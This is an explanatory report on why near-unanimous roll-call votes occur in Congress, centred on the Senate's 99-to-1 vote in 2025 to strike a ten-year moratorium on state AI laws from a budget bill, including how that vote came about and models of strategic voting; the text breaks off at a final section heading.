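# Why Lopsided Votes Happen on Technology Issues and What They Predict

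## What is a lopsided vote, and how does one come to be recorded?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republicans controlled both chambers. Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the Senate effort for the ban, told colleagues just before the vote that a softer version would have passed easily a few hours earlier.

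In this report, a lopsided vote is a roll call in which about nine in ten or more of those voting take the same side. In a full Senate that means 90 of 100 members, and in a full House about 392 of 435. A roll call is a vote in which each legislator's choice is recorded by name. Congress settles much of its business without one, and this definition excludes those decisions.

### Decisions that leave no tally

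The simplest method is the voice vote. Members call out yea or nay, and the presiding officer judges which side is louder. Under the U.S. Senate's definition, the record includes neither names nor totals. If the presiding officer thinks the outcome is not in doubt, the officer can skip the calling-out and announce that "without objection" the amendment is agreed to. According to *Voting in the Senate*, a Congressional Research Service guide, an objection at that point only obliges senators to hold a formal vote. By contrast, a single objection blocks a request for unanimous consent. In a division, senators stand and the presiding officer counts them, but the record shows only which side won.

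Getting a roll call is easy. Any senator who has the floor can ask for "the yeas and nays", and the request succeeds if 11 senators, one-fifth of the 51 needed for a quorum, raise their hands. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators almost always support the request. In the House, a fifth of the members present can demand the yeas and nays, 44 members can demand a recorded vote, and a single member can force a roll call by objecting that too few members are in the chamber.

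A lopsided tally usually exists because someone wanted votes recorded by name. The Senate's AI vote nearly had no tally. According to the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of floor proceedings, Cruz suggested that the Senate adopt the amendment striking the ban by voice vote, but Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had offered it, asked for the yeas and nays. The log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) lists two other amendments within the same hour or so, one on unemployment payments to millionaires and one on Medicaid eligibility, and senators adopted both by voice. Neither has a tally, but that does not prove senators agreed. Ron Wyden of Oregon spoke against the unemployment amendment and asked for a roll call, then dropped the request.

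The House passes many measures without a recorded vote. Of the 1,032 measures that reached the House floor in 2023 and 2024, 681 first came up under a fast procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). Suspension allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and it requires a two-thirds majority. The House approved 447 of the 681 by voice. Members obtained record votes on the other 234, and 225 of those passed. At least 225 House roll calls in two years therefore had margins of two to one or better, largely because leaders choose suspension for bills they expect to have the votes. Recorded votes were even rarer for laws over the long run. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, found that 11.9% of the bills signed in that period had a recorded House vote and 7.9% had a recorded Senate vote.

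### The question put to members

The meaning of a margin also depends on the choice members faced. An amendment changes part of a bill, and an amendment to strike removes a part. A vote on final passage decides whether the chamber approves the whole text. When that text combines many unrelated provisions, the final vote is a package vote, and a member who dislikes one provision must either accept it or vote against the whole bill.

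The House's 215 to 214 vote was on a package that included the AI ban. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists 215 Republicans in favour, two against and one voting present; all 212 Democrats who voted were opposed. The bill centred on extending the 2017 tax cuts, so nobody can tell from the roll call how many of the 215 wanted the AI ban.

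In the Senate, by contrast, Blackburn's amendment let members vote on the AI section almost separately from the rest of the bill. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012", though that section also offered states extra broadband money. Less than eight hours later, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the one senator who had voted to keep the AI section, voted against the bill.

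Comparing the House and Senate margins exaggerates how far opinion moved between May and July, because party loyalty on a tax bill decided the May result.

### Reconciliation, the Byrd Rule and the vote-a-rama

The AI ban was in a tax bill because of a budget procedure called reconciliation. Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Reconciliation, which dates from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), both chambers adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The committees draft their parts, and Congress has generally combined these into one large bill. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills and enacted 24. Backers of a policy that could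 not get 60 votes by itself therefore have a strong reason to seek a place for it in such a bill.

The Byrd Rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. A senator can object to a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, now reviews drafts beforehand. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, Cruz and his colleagues complied with the rule by turning the House's outright ban on state AI laws into a condition on the extra broadband grants. The parliamentarian accepted that version.

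Once the 20 hours of debate run out, senators can still offer unlimited amendments but can no longer debate them. They usually get two minutes, split between the sides, to explain each amendment before voting on it. This series of votes, called a vote-a-rama, often runs through the night. The one in the summer of 2025 lasted 27 hours, and the roll call on the AI ban opened at 4:09 a.m.

Much of a vote-a-rama is position-taking, which means voting to be seen holding a view, whatever the effect on policy. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists 17 roll calls on motions to send the 2025 bill back to a committee, all of which failed with no more than 49 votes. Their sponsors could have predicted this, so these look like messaging votes, which a party stages to show where each side stands with no real prospect of changing the law. This doesn't show that the AI vote, which did change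 the bill, was of the same kind, but senators cast it in the middle of a long session of that sort of voting.

### Preemption and salience

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. Floor preemption overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. The federal minimum wage works roughly this way, since states may set a higher one. A federal standard can also override stricter state rules. The AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed period without putting a comprehensive federal standard in their place. A legislator can consistently oppose a moratorium and favour a single national rule, and a vote on the moratorium does not distinguish that legislator from one who wants states left alone permanently.

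Salience is the amount of public attention an issue receives. A legislator can side with an industry on an obscure clause with little political risk. That becomes harder when governors and reporters are watching the clause, and by the time of the Senate vote, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. Salience also fades, so a vote cast at its height may poorly predict a vote on similar language a year later.

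### How common lopsided votes are

There seems to be no published count of recent roll calls in which at least nine in ten votes went the same way. The National Archives' *How to Find Congressional Voting Records* reports that its legislative archivists know of no single list even of unanimous roll calls. But figures on party division give an upper limit on the number.

Since 1953 Congressional Quarterly has counted party-unity votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. Such a vote cannot be lopsided. If 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats all vote, at least 24 Democrats must oppose the Republican majority, so the widest possible result is 76 to 24. The share of roll calls that are lopsided therefore cannot exceed the share that are not party-unity votes.

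In 2025 that ceiling was just under 15% of roll calls. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026), which carries on the Congressional Quarterly series, reports 616 party-unity votes in the Senate and 254 in the House, a record 85.3% of all roll calls. That leaves about 150 of roughly 1,020. The 2022 figures in Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024) imply a ceiling of about 17% in the Senate and 47% in the House.

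The true share must be lower, perhaps a lot lower, because the remainder also includes votes such as a 60 to 40 vote that splits both parties. In the 2025 vote-a-rama, for example, 40 of the 43 roll calls were party-unity votes. The other three ended 21 to 79, 22 to 78 and 99 to 1, and only the last, the AI vote, qualifies as lopsided.

Roll Call warns that procedural votes inflate its party-unity figure, because the Senate votes once to end debate on a nominee and again to confirm the same person, and each vote counts. All these percentages also leave out anything the chambers agreed to by voice vote. Agreement in Congress is therefore much more common than the rarity of 99-to-1 roll-call votes suggests.

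### Three readings of a near-unanimous defeat

Three different explanations could each produce a tally like the Senate's, and they lead to different forecasts.

A vote can be lopsided because nearly all the legislators share a stable dislike of the policy. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, described the 99-1 vote this way. In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the Senate had come together to declare that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". If she was right about all 99, later attempts to override state AI laws should also fail by wide margins, even when few people are paying attention.

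Another reading is that most of the 99 senators were displaying a position after others had settled the outcome. A legislator is pivotal when changing that one vote would change the result. The underlying count is the split that would have appeared if each senator had believed their own vote was pivotal, and it may be very different from the tally. With 47 Democrats united and a Republican vice president to break ties, four Republican defectors were enough to remove the AI section. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the ban's defeat to a small Republican rebellion. For the other Republicans, a no vote could no longer save the ban and would have put them on record against a popular cause. Cruz's remark that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter fits this reading well. If this reading is right, the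 underlying count could have been as close as 51 to 49, and a similar measure could pass as soon as two or three senators changed sides.

Finally, senators may have rejected one text, or one procedure, while still supporting its aim. Blackburn spoke on the floor of "problems with the language" and regretted that she and Cruz had found no compromise. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said after the vote that he would keep working for preemption. If many of the 99 agreed with Guthrie, preemption should return in another form, such as a separate bill with a federal standard attached or with exemptions for child-safety laws.

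More than one of these explanations can be true, since different senators had different reasons. Cantwell's statement fits two of them. She defended state consumer laws, then added that the vote would let senators work together on a federal framework for AI. The roll call doesn't record motives, so separating the explanations takes other evidence, above all how the same legislators bargained and voted while the result was still in doubt. A unanimous vote also doesn't by itself show that anything will follow. That same night, while urging colleagues to support her unemployment amendment, Joni Ernst of Iowa recalled that the Senate had once approved a similar proposal by 100 to 0 and that it never became law.

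## What happened when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the AI moratorium?

The moratorium lost its majority on the evening of 30 June 2025. Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had reached with Ted Cruz the day before, and Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, announced her support for removing the ban. On the public evidence, opponents then had 51 or 52 votes, barely enough to win, but several hours later 99 senators voted to remove it.

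### A clause the House barely noticed

According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 blog post, a year before the bill. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each asked for federal law to override state AI rules. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, which OpenAI proposed making voluntary. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, made the proposal closest to what Congress later considered, a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models until national standards existed.

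Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The House Energy and Commerce Committee then wrote a ten-year ban, with no national standard attached, into its part of the budget bill. Jay Obernolte, one of the ban's main supporters in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

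The House passed the package by 215 to 214, and at least one member who voted for it did not know it contained the ban. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 article for The Verge, Nguyen quotes a 3 June post by Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who called the ban a violation of states' rights and said she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". A no vote from her would have defeated the bill 214 to 215, though leaders would probably have dropped the AI clause first to save the tax bill.

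Greene's inattention was not unusual. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* dates the growth of opposition to the weeks after House passage. Greene also threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. Because the House majority was so thin, her threat gave Senate leaders a reason to worry about the clause.

### Who pushed for the ban and who fought it

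Much of the technology industry wanted the ban, although some companies preferred to let others ask for it. A consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had become the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules. A lobbyist called the clause a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and said that the larger companies all wanted it but had feared looking greedy. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was also pressing for the ban. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, publicly endorsed preemption, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

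The opposition was much broader. Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, sent Congress a letter against the ban, according to the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who was press secretary in Donald Trump's first term, led the effort. State attorneys general also opposed the ban, 40 of them according to the Senate Commerce Committee release and 37 according to Nguyen. Legislators from all 50 states objected too, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

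The attorneys general warned that the ban would nullify laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, automated phone scams and software that helps landlords set rents. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, organised more than 140 civil society groups against the ban. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

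On the right, the ban's opponents included the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation. Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who hosts the daily show *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, attacked it as an "AI amnesty". Obsolete's consultant divided the Republican lawmakers who opposed the ban into those who disliked favours for big technology companies, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri, and those who cared about states' rights. The two groups could vote together to remove the clause without agreeing on what federal AI law should say. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said of the wider coalition: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

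### The broadband condition

On 5 June, the Senate Commerce Committee released Cruz's rewrite, which made the ban a condition on broadband money to satisfy the Byrd Rule. It offered states $500 million in new grants, and a state that took any of the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The grants were added to BEAD, an existing $42.5 billion programme that pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition risked losing its whole share of the $42.5 billion.

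Several insiders, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas and Vice President JD Vance, still expected the parliamentarian to strike the clause, but on 21 June she let it stay. Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades who was now lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him. Five days later the parliamentarian reopened the question. Critics had argued that the wording might let the Commerce Department withhold the $42.5 billion even from states that took no new money, and the revised text ruled out that reading.

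Under the final wording of the moratorium the Senate rejected, a state that declined the new grants could keep enforcing its AI laws. Rich states with many AI laws could have afforded to decline, but poorer rural states would have found it harder. Obsolete reports that Montana's BEAD broadband allocation equals 22% of its state budget, while New York's, which is similar in size, equals 0.3%. Tying the moratorium to broadband funding let it survive the Byrd Rule but made it less popular with Republicans from rural states. Axios reported that the link "backfired" because it let groups warn that all the rural internet money was at risk.

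### The five-year deal and its collapse

By 26 June Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed a letter asking John Thune, the Republican leader, to remove the clause. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had also raised concerns. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported the next day that most of the 47 Democrats appeared ready to vote to remove the clause.

Then, on Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted general laws on matters such as child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's rights over their own name, image and voice. Blackburn cared about the last of these because Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act to stop AI tools from copying artists' voices. But under the text in the Congressional Record, the exempted laws had to address AI "without undue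 or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, judged that this wording would fail to protect the laws its drafters meant to spare and would cause a lot of litigation.

On Monday morning, people on both sides thought the matter was over. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes a post its author wrote that day, lamenting that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. Nguyen reports that the five-year version seemed to have enough Republican votes to pass.

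Nguyen's account of the next twenty hours relies heavily on Bannon, Davis and Republican staff. At 8 a.m. Davis called Bannon, told him the compromise was worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of his show. That morning Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she left the deal. Meanwhile, a coalition of more than 130 children's safety and consumer protection groups publicly opposed the compromise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

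At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had changed her mind, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters otherwise. At 8 p.m. Blackburn confirmed it in a statement that called the Cruz text "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed her own amendment to strike the section, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Collins signed on soon afterwards. Cruz told a reporter that the night was young. According to Nguyen, the ban's supporters were waiting for Trump to endorse the deal publicly. An announcement was rumoured for 1 a.m., but he never made one.

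Shortly before the roll call, Thune obtained consent to take up six amendments, starting with the Blackburn-Cruz compromise and then Blackburn's motion to strike the moratorium. Cruz called up the compromise, said that Trump had described it to him as "a terrific agreement", and withdrew it. He blamed its failure on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and others on the left. As Brown and O'Brien point out, he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the ban. Cruz then asked for a voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and on 3 July the House accepted the Senate's bill without it by 218 to 214.

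### Reconstructing the underlying count

Nobody has published a whip count for the amendment, so the table bases the underlying count on public commitments. It counts all 47 members of the Democratic caucus as votes to remove the ban, and every Republican who had not committed to removing it as a vote to keep it.

| Moment | Remove the ban | Keep the ban | Result on those numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
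| 26 June: Blackburn, Hawley and Paul oppose the ban | 50 | 50 | Ban stays |
| 29 June: Blackburn makes her deal with Cruz | 49 | 51 | Ban stays |
| 30 June, about 9 p.m.: Blackburn files her amendment | 50 | 50 | Ban stays |
| 30 June, about 10 p.m.: Collins joins | 51 | 49 | Ban goes |
| 1 July, after 4 a.m.: the recorded vote | 99 | 1 | Ban goes |

An amendment needs more votes for it than against it, so a 50 to 50 tie would have defeated Blackburn's amendment and left the moratorium in the bill. Vice President Vance could have voted in a tie, but he would not have needed to. The Congressional Record shows three other amendments failing 50 to 50 during that session. One would have ended a scholarship programme for private and religious schools, another would have spent airport rents on aviation safety, and the third would have cut money for the White House budget office. Republicans needed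 Vance's vote only to pass something, as when the bill itself passed 51 to 50.

Opponents of the ban did not have enough votes to defeat it until Collins joined them, so her commitment mattered more than any other that evening, except possibly Blackburn's.

The 99 to 1 result was also more secure than 51 to 49 would have been. One senator changing sides would have turned 51 to 49 into a tie and saved the ban, while at 99 to 1 it would have taken 49. Only four of the 53 Republicans, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins, appear in the count of 51. Tillis voted to keep the ban. The other 48 Republicans voted to remove it and made up nearly half of the 99.

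This reconstruction could be too low or too high. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also cosponsored Blackburn's amendment, which would make 52. The Congressional Record (2025) lists her for that session but gives no time, so she may have added her name after the roll call. If Cramer and Scott had acted on their concerns and voted for it, the total would have been 54. Davis said that night that more than three Republicans were ready to defect. But the Texas Tribune counted only "most" Democrats, and Cruz had hours to look for one who would help him. All 47 did vote to remove the ban in the end, but by then a Democrat had nothing to gain by defecting. The best estimate seems to be between 51 and 54.

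The same arithmetic casts some doubt on Cruz's statement that the compromise "would have passed easily". Even with Blackburn's support, it had at most 51 votes if the Democrats, Hawley and Paul all opposed it. If Collins had also opposed it, Vance would have had to break a tie, and if Murkowski had joined her, it would have failed. Cruz may have known of Democrats willing to vote for a shorter ban with exemptions, or Collins and Murkowski may have accepted that version. Otherwise the deal would have passed narrowly, if at all.

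### Four accounts of the other 48 votes

Bannon and Davis claim credit for the vote. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times in a day, and Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI". The timing supports their claim about Blackburn, who reversed her position within hours of their campaign, and Bannon knew of the reversal before her colleagues did. Staff and lobbyists on the losing side told Nguyen that the two men were responsible. Van Beek, who was on the winning side, agreed that events "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe".

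Yet Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. Axios attributes her decision mainly to Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety legislation, and both gave her reason to worry about the "undue burden" wording regardless of Bannon. The groups that wrote against the compromise on the same Monday raised the same concern. An average of 90 contacts per senator also seems modest for moving 48 people. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*, which carries another Associated Press story, credits a wider group of conservatives, including governors, lawmakers and think tanks, who had been eroding support for some time. Davis probably deserves more credit for his less visible contact with Trump. He says he texted Trump to advise neutrality while Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David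 Sacks pressed the other way. Trump stayed silent, though that doesn't prove Davis was the reason.

Another explanation, and the first that occurred to many people who saw the tally, is that Republicans abandoned an unpopular clause once their votes could no longer save it. Nguyen gives a similar account, in which the remaining Republicans, with "no president to hide behind", gave up at 4 a.m. Cruz's own vote is the best evidence. He had written the Senate text and had just defended it on the floor, yet he voted to remove it, so a vote for removal did not necessarily mean that a senator disliked the clause.

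Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and one of the moratorium's most vocal supporters, rejected that story. He wrote that the vote was not a "preference cascade", in which people abandon a position one after another as they see others do so. By his account, Blackburn's reversal had thrown Republicans into chaos just before the vote on the whole budget bill. Leaders wanted a 100 to 0 vote to reunite the party and signal that the tally did not reflect senators' real positions, but Tillis, who had hardly been involved, cast the one dissenting vote.

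Republican leaders had a motive to drop the moratorium. Three Republicans voted against the final bill, and a fourth would have defeated it. Thune had arranged for the two AI amendments to come up together, and Blackburn ended her speech by urging colleagues to vote yes and then "pass this bill". Opponents had feared that Thune would restore the moratorium through a late "wraparound" amendment, a catch-all text that the majority passes on a party-line vote. Republicans adopted late amendments of that kind by 51 to 50, but left the moratorium out.

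However, Chilson mistakenly thought that Cruz, rather than Blackburn, had moved the amendment to strike. Cruz's request for a voice vote is also hard to reconcile with a plan for a unanimous roll call, since a voice vote would have left no count to explain. Perhaps leaders preferred no recorded vote and settled for unanimity once Blackburn insisted on one, but no Republican leader seems to have confirmed this publicly. Chilson also had an interest in making the defeat look small, just as Bannon and Davis had an interest in making it look large.

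Cruz said he withdrew the compromise because many colleagues did not want to vote on the matter. Of the four accounts, this one has the best evidence, because he gave it before the tally and acted on it by asking for a voice vote. But senators could have been reluctant for two different reasons. Some may have supported the ban and feared their voters, while others may have opposed it and feared the party's leaders, the industry's donors or Trump, who had reportedly approved the deal.

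These accounts overlap more than their proponents admit. Bannon and Davis mostly explain how the opponents got from 49 votes to 51. Chilson's account and the rush for the exits explain how 51 became 99. Both could be partly right if a few more Republicans defected and leaders then released the rest. None of the accounts can show how the other 48 senators would have voted if Collins had stayed with her party and each of their votes could have decided the result. Only a private whip count, or frank testimony from several of those senators, could settle that. Insiders read the tally according to their interests. A senior Democratic aide told Axios that the vote exposed weaknesses in Cruz's authority as committee chair. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, said Blackburn's broken agreement had stalled what momentum her children's safety bill had left.

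### Why Tillis voted no

Reports offer several reasons for Tillis's vote, the only one to keep the ban, but quote no explanation from him. Brown and O'Brien mention that he opposed the broader budget bill. Nguyen stresses that he had just announced his retirement after clashing with Trump over the bill's health care provisions. Tillis said two days before the vote that leaving gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but he was speaking about his retirement in general.

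Another story that circulated afterwards was that Tillis voted against every amendment on principle. The tallies make this unlikely. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's log (2025) includes a 53 to 47 vote to waive budget rules for another Blackburn amendment, which would have barred federal health funding for people without verified citizenship or immigration status. Republicans held exactly 53 seats, so either Tillis voted for the waiver, or he opposed it and a Democrat crossed over to support a Republican immigration measure. The first is far more plausible, although the log doesn't include names.

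Tillis's opposition to the bill does not fully explain his vote either, since Collins and Paul also disliked parts of the bill and voted to remove the ban. Given Greene's threat in the House, a senator who wanted the bill to fail had a tactical reason to keep the AI clause in it, but nobody has reported that Tillis thought this way. He may simply have favoured the moratorium, and he had less to lose by voting for it because he was not running again.

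## Why do legislators join a side that has already won?

After Susan Collins came out against the AI moratorium, a senator who wanted to keep it could no longer save it by voting for it. Political scientists have several explanations for how legislators vote in that position. Some imply that the 99 senators would vote the same way again, and others imply that many would not.

### When one vote cannot change the result

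In a simple model, a member places value u on a policy, loses r in reputation by voting against the crowd, and has probability p of casting the deciding vote. The expected gain from voting against the crowd is therefore p × u, and the member should hold out only if this is greater than r.

A senator for whom u is 10 and r is 1 will hold out if the count is close enough for p to be 0.2, because the expected benefit of 2 exceeds the penalty of 1. If p is 0, holding out brings the same penalty and no benefit, so the senator joins the majority. The tipping point is where p equals r divided by u, which is 0.1 for this senator.

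The same arithmetic can turn a 51 to 49 split into a 99 to 1 vote. Suppose that 51 senators want to remove the ban and 49 want to keep it, and that there is a 5% chance that one of the 51 will change sides at the last minute. One defection would produce a tie and save the ban, so p is 0.05 for each of the 49. Suppose also that 30 of them are lukewarm, with u at 10 and r at 1. Holding out is worth only 0.5 to them, which is less than r, so they switch, and the count becomes 81 to 19. Another 18 are keen, with u at 50, and at first they hold out because 0.05 times 50 is 2.5, which is more than r. But with 81 votes on the other side, it would take 31 defections to save the ban, so p falls to almost nothing and the 18 switch too. The last senator is retiring and enjoys dissent, so r is negative and that senator doesn't switch. The vote is 99 to 1, although the senators' views on the ban are still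 split 51 to 49.

With these invented numbers, keen supporters give up last. Ted Cruz's vote to remove his own text therefore suggests that he thought he had almost no chance of saving it.

When p is zero, members do whatever is best for their reputations, which can also mean voting with the losing side. In June 1990 the House voted on a constitutional amendment against flag burning, which was popular with the public but which many members privately disliked. It needed two-thirds of the 431 members voting, so 144 noes were enough to defeat it. When the noes reached 144, 163 members had voted yes and 124 had not yet voted. Of those 124, 91 (73%) then voted yes, compared with 53% of the members who had voted earlier, and the difference came mostly from Democrats. Members who wait are probably more torn than members who vote at once, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Still, many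 members seem to have waited until a yes vote could no longer help pass the amendment.

A settled result therefore produces a near-unanimous tally only if r favors the same side for almost everyone, and often it doesn't. Kirkland and Slapin studied 35 years of voting in the US House and found that ideologically extreme members became less loyal to their party when it held the majority. Their theory is that these members take positions that suit their extreme constituents when policy is likely to move in their preferred direction anyway. If some Republican voters had badly wanted the AI ban, a few senators from safe seats would have had a reason to vote for it at 4 a.m., when their votes could no longer change the result. Only Thom Tillis voted for it, and he was leaving the Senate.

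Researchers disagree about whether senators weigh the chance that their vote will decide the outcome. The Senate calls the roll alphabetically, and Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild*, found that senators near the start of the alphabet voted with the majority of their own party less often than senators near the end. They concluded that early voters defect and leave later colleagues to supply the votes the party needs. But Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress*, found no such pattern in the Senate between 2013 and 2022, in the House or in three state legislatures. He also examined some of the most salient bills of the past two decades and found no case in which a senator voted against constituents and was pivotal.

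Zelizer's results probably describe the current Senate better, and they make it hard to believe that senators calculate p precisely. However, he mainly tests for small differences in p between the first and last names on a roll call, and senators can notice that a tied fight has become a lost one without calculating anything.

### Real agreement

None of this matters if nearly everyone dislikes the proposal, because in the model a member who dislikes it has a u of zero or less and votes against it whatever p is. Matsusaka (2025) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. He concluded that elections usually select candidates who share their voters' ideology, and that members then vote by that ideology, mostly regardless of what constituents want on a particular issue. Concern about re-election seemed to influence individual votes much less. Party pressure explained some votes against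 constituents' wishes, but its effect was modest and the evidence for it was not entirely robust.

If that were true of every roll call, most of the 99 senators would have held the views their votes implied. But the finding describes how members vote in general, and it may not apply to a roll call whose result everybody already knew. Ideology was also an unclear guide to the AI moratorium, because a conservative could dislike both state regulation and Congress overriding the states.

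Members who really agreed with the winning side would have opposed the proposal while the count was close, and would oppose it again later when few people were paying attention. If the underlying count was between 51 and 54 against, only four to seven Republicans opposed it before the vote. The other Republicans' silence is ambiguous, since a senator who dislikes a clause may keep quiet to spare the party's leaders trouble.

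### The vote as a public position

David Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) explains members' behaviour by their wish for re-election. It defines position-taking as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement", and a roll call vote can be such a statement. Voters find it hard to tell which member caused a law to pass, so they judge members by the positions they take. Mayhew calls the position itself "the political commodity" because a member doesn't need to make good things happen, only to say pleasing things about them.

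Mayhew also noted that members tend to waffle when their constituents are divided, while strong declarations are called for when constituents solidly agree. A roll call makes waffling difficult, but members who cast the same vote can still give different reasons for it, as Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell did over the AI moratorium.

The effect of positions on elections is hard to measure. Mayhew cites an estimate that an unusually liberal Republican in the House would win at least 6% more of the two-party vote than an extreme conservative in the same district. That estimate concerns a member's whole record, and he thought that most single roll calls draw little attention at home. *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives* offers a plausible reason a senator would still give up a policy for the sake of one vote. Members are so anxious to keep their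 seats that they treat each vote as if it were certain to become a campaign issue. In the model, r then measures the electoral harm members fear, which may be much greater than the harm voters would actually do.

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold explained when legislators have reason to fear punishment from voters. Voters can punish a member for a bad outcome only if they notice it, connect it to something the government did and connect that to the member's own action. Arnold called this traceability, and it differed sharply between the House and Senate votes on the AI ban. House members could plausibly say, as Marjorie Taylor Greene did, that they had missed one clause of a tax bill, but senators voted on that clause almost by itself. A legislator with the same opinion of the ban throughout could have voted for the bill in May and against the ban in July.

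Party leaders have a reason to move difficult choices into procedural votes, which voters find harder to follow. These votes seem to protect members less than leaders might hope. Carson, Crespin and Madonna (2014) found in *Procedural Signaling, Party Loyalty, and Traceability in the U.S. House of Representatives* that moderates were much less likely than the most liberal members of their party to support the leadership on procedural votes, even when the majority leader signalled the party's position.

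Kent Weaver argued in a 1986 article on blame avoidance that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians work harder to escape blame than to earn credit. The strategies he listed include keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and jumping on the bandwagon of a popular alternative. Cruz used all three within a few minutes when he withdrew his compromise, blamed others for its failure and voted with the majority.

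Position-taking and blame avoidance can produce the same tally, but they lead members to behave differently before the vote. A member who wants to display a position wants a recorded vote, as Blackburn did, while one who is avoiding blame would prefer a voice vote, as Cruz did. Blame avoidance seems to better describe most of the 48 Republicans who joined late, if Cruz was right about their reluctance to vote.

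Once a roll call cannot affect policy, party leaders also have less reason to pressure members. Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, compared how members of the 1989–90 Congress voted on abortion with the positions they took elsewhere, such as in speeches. Party had more influence on the roll calls, which they attribute to the direct connection between roll calls and policy. If they are right, constituents should matter more and party less when the outcome of a roll call is already settled.

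### Following colleagues and following leaders

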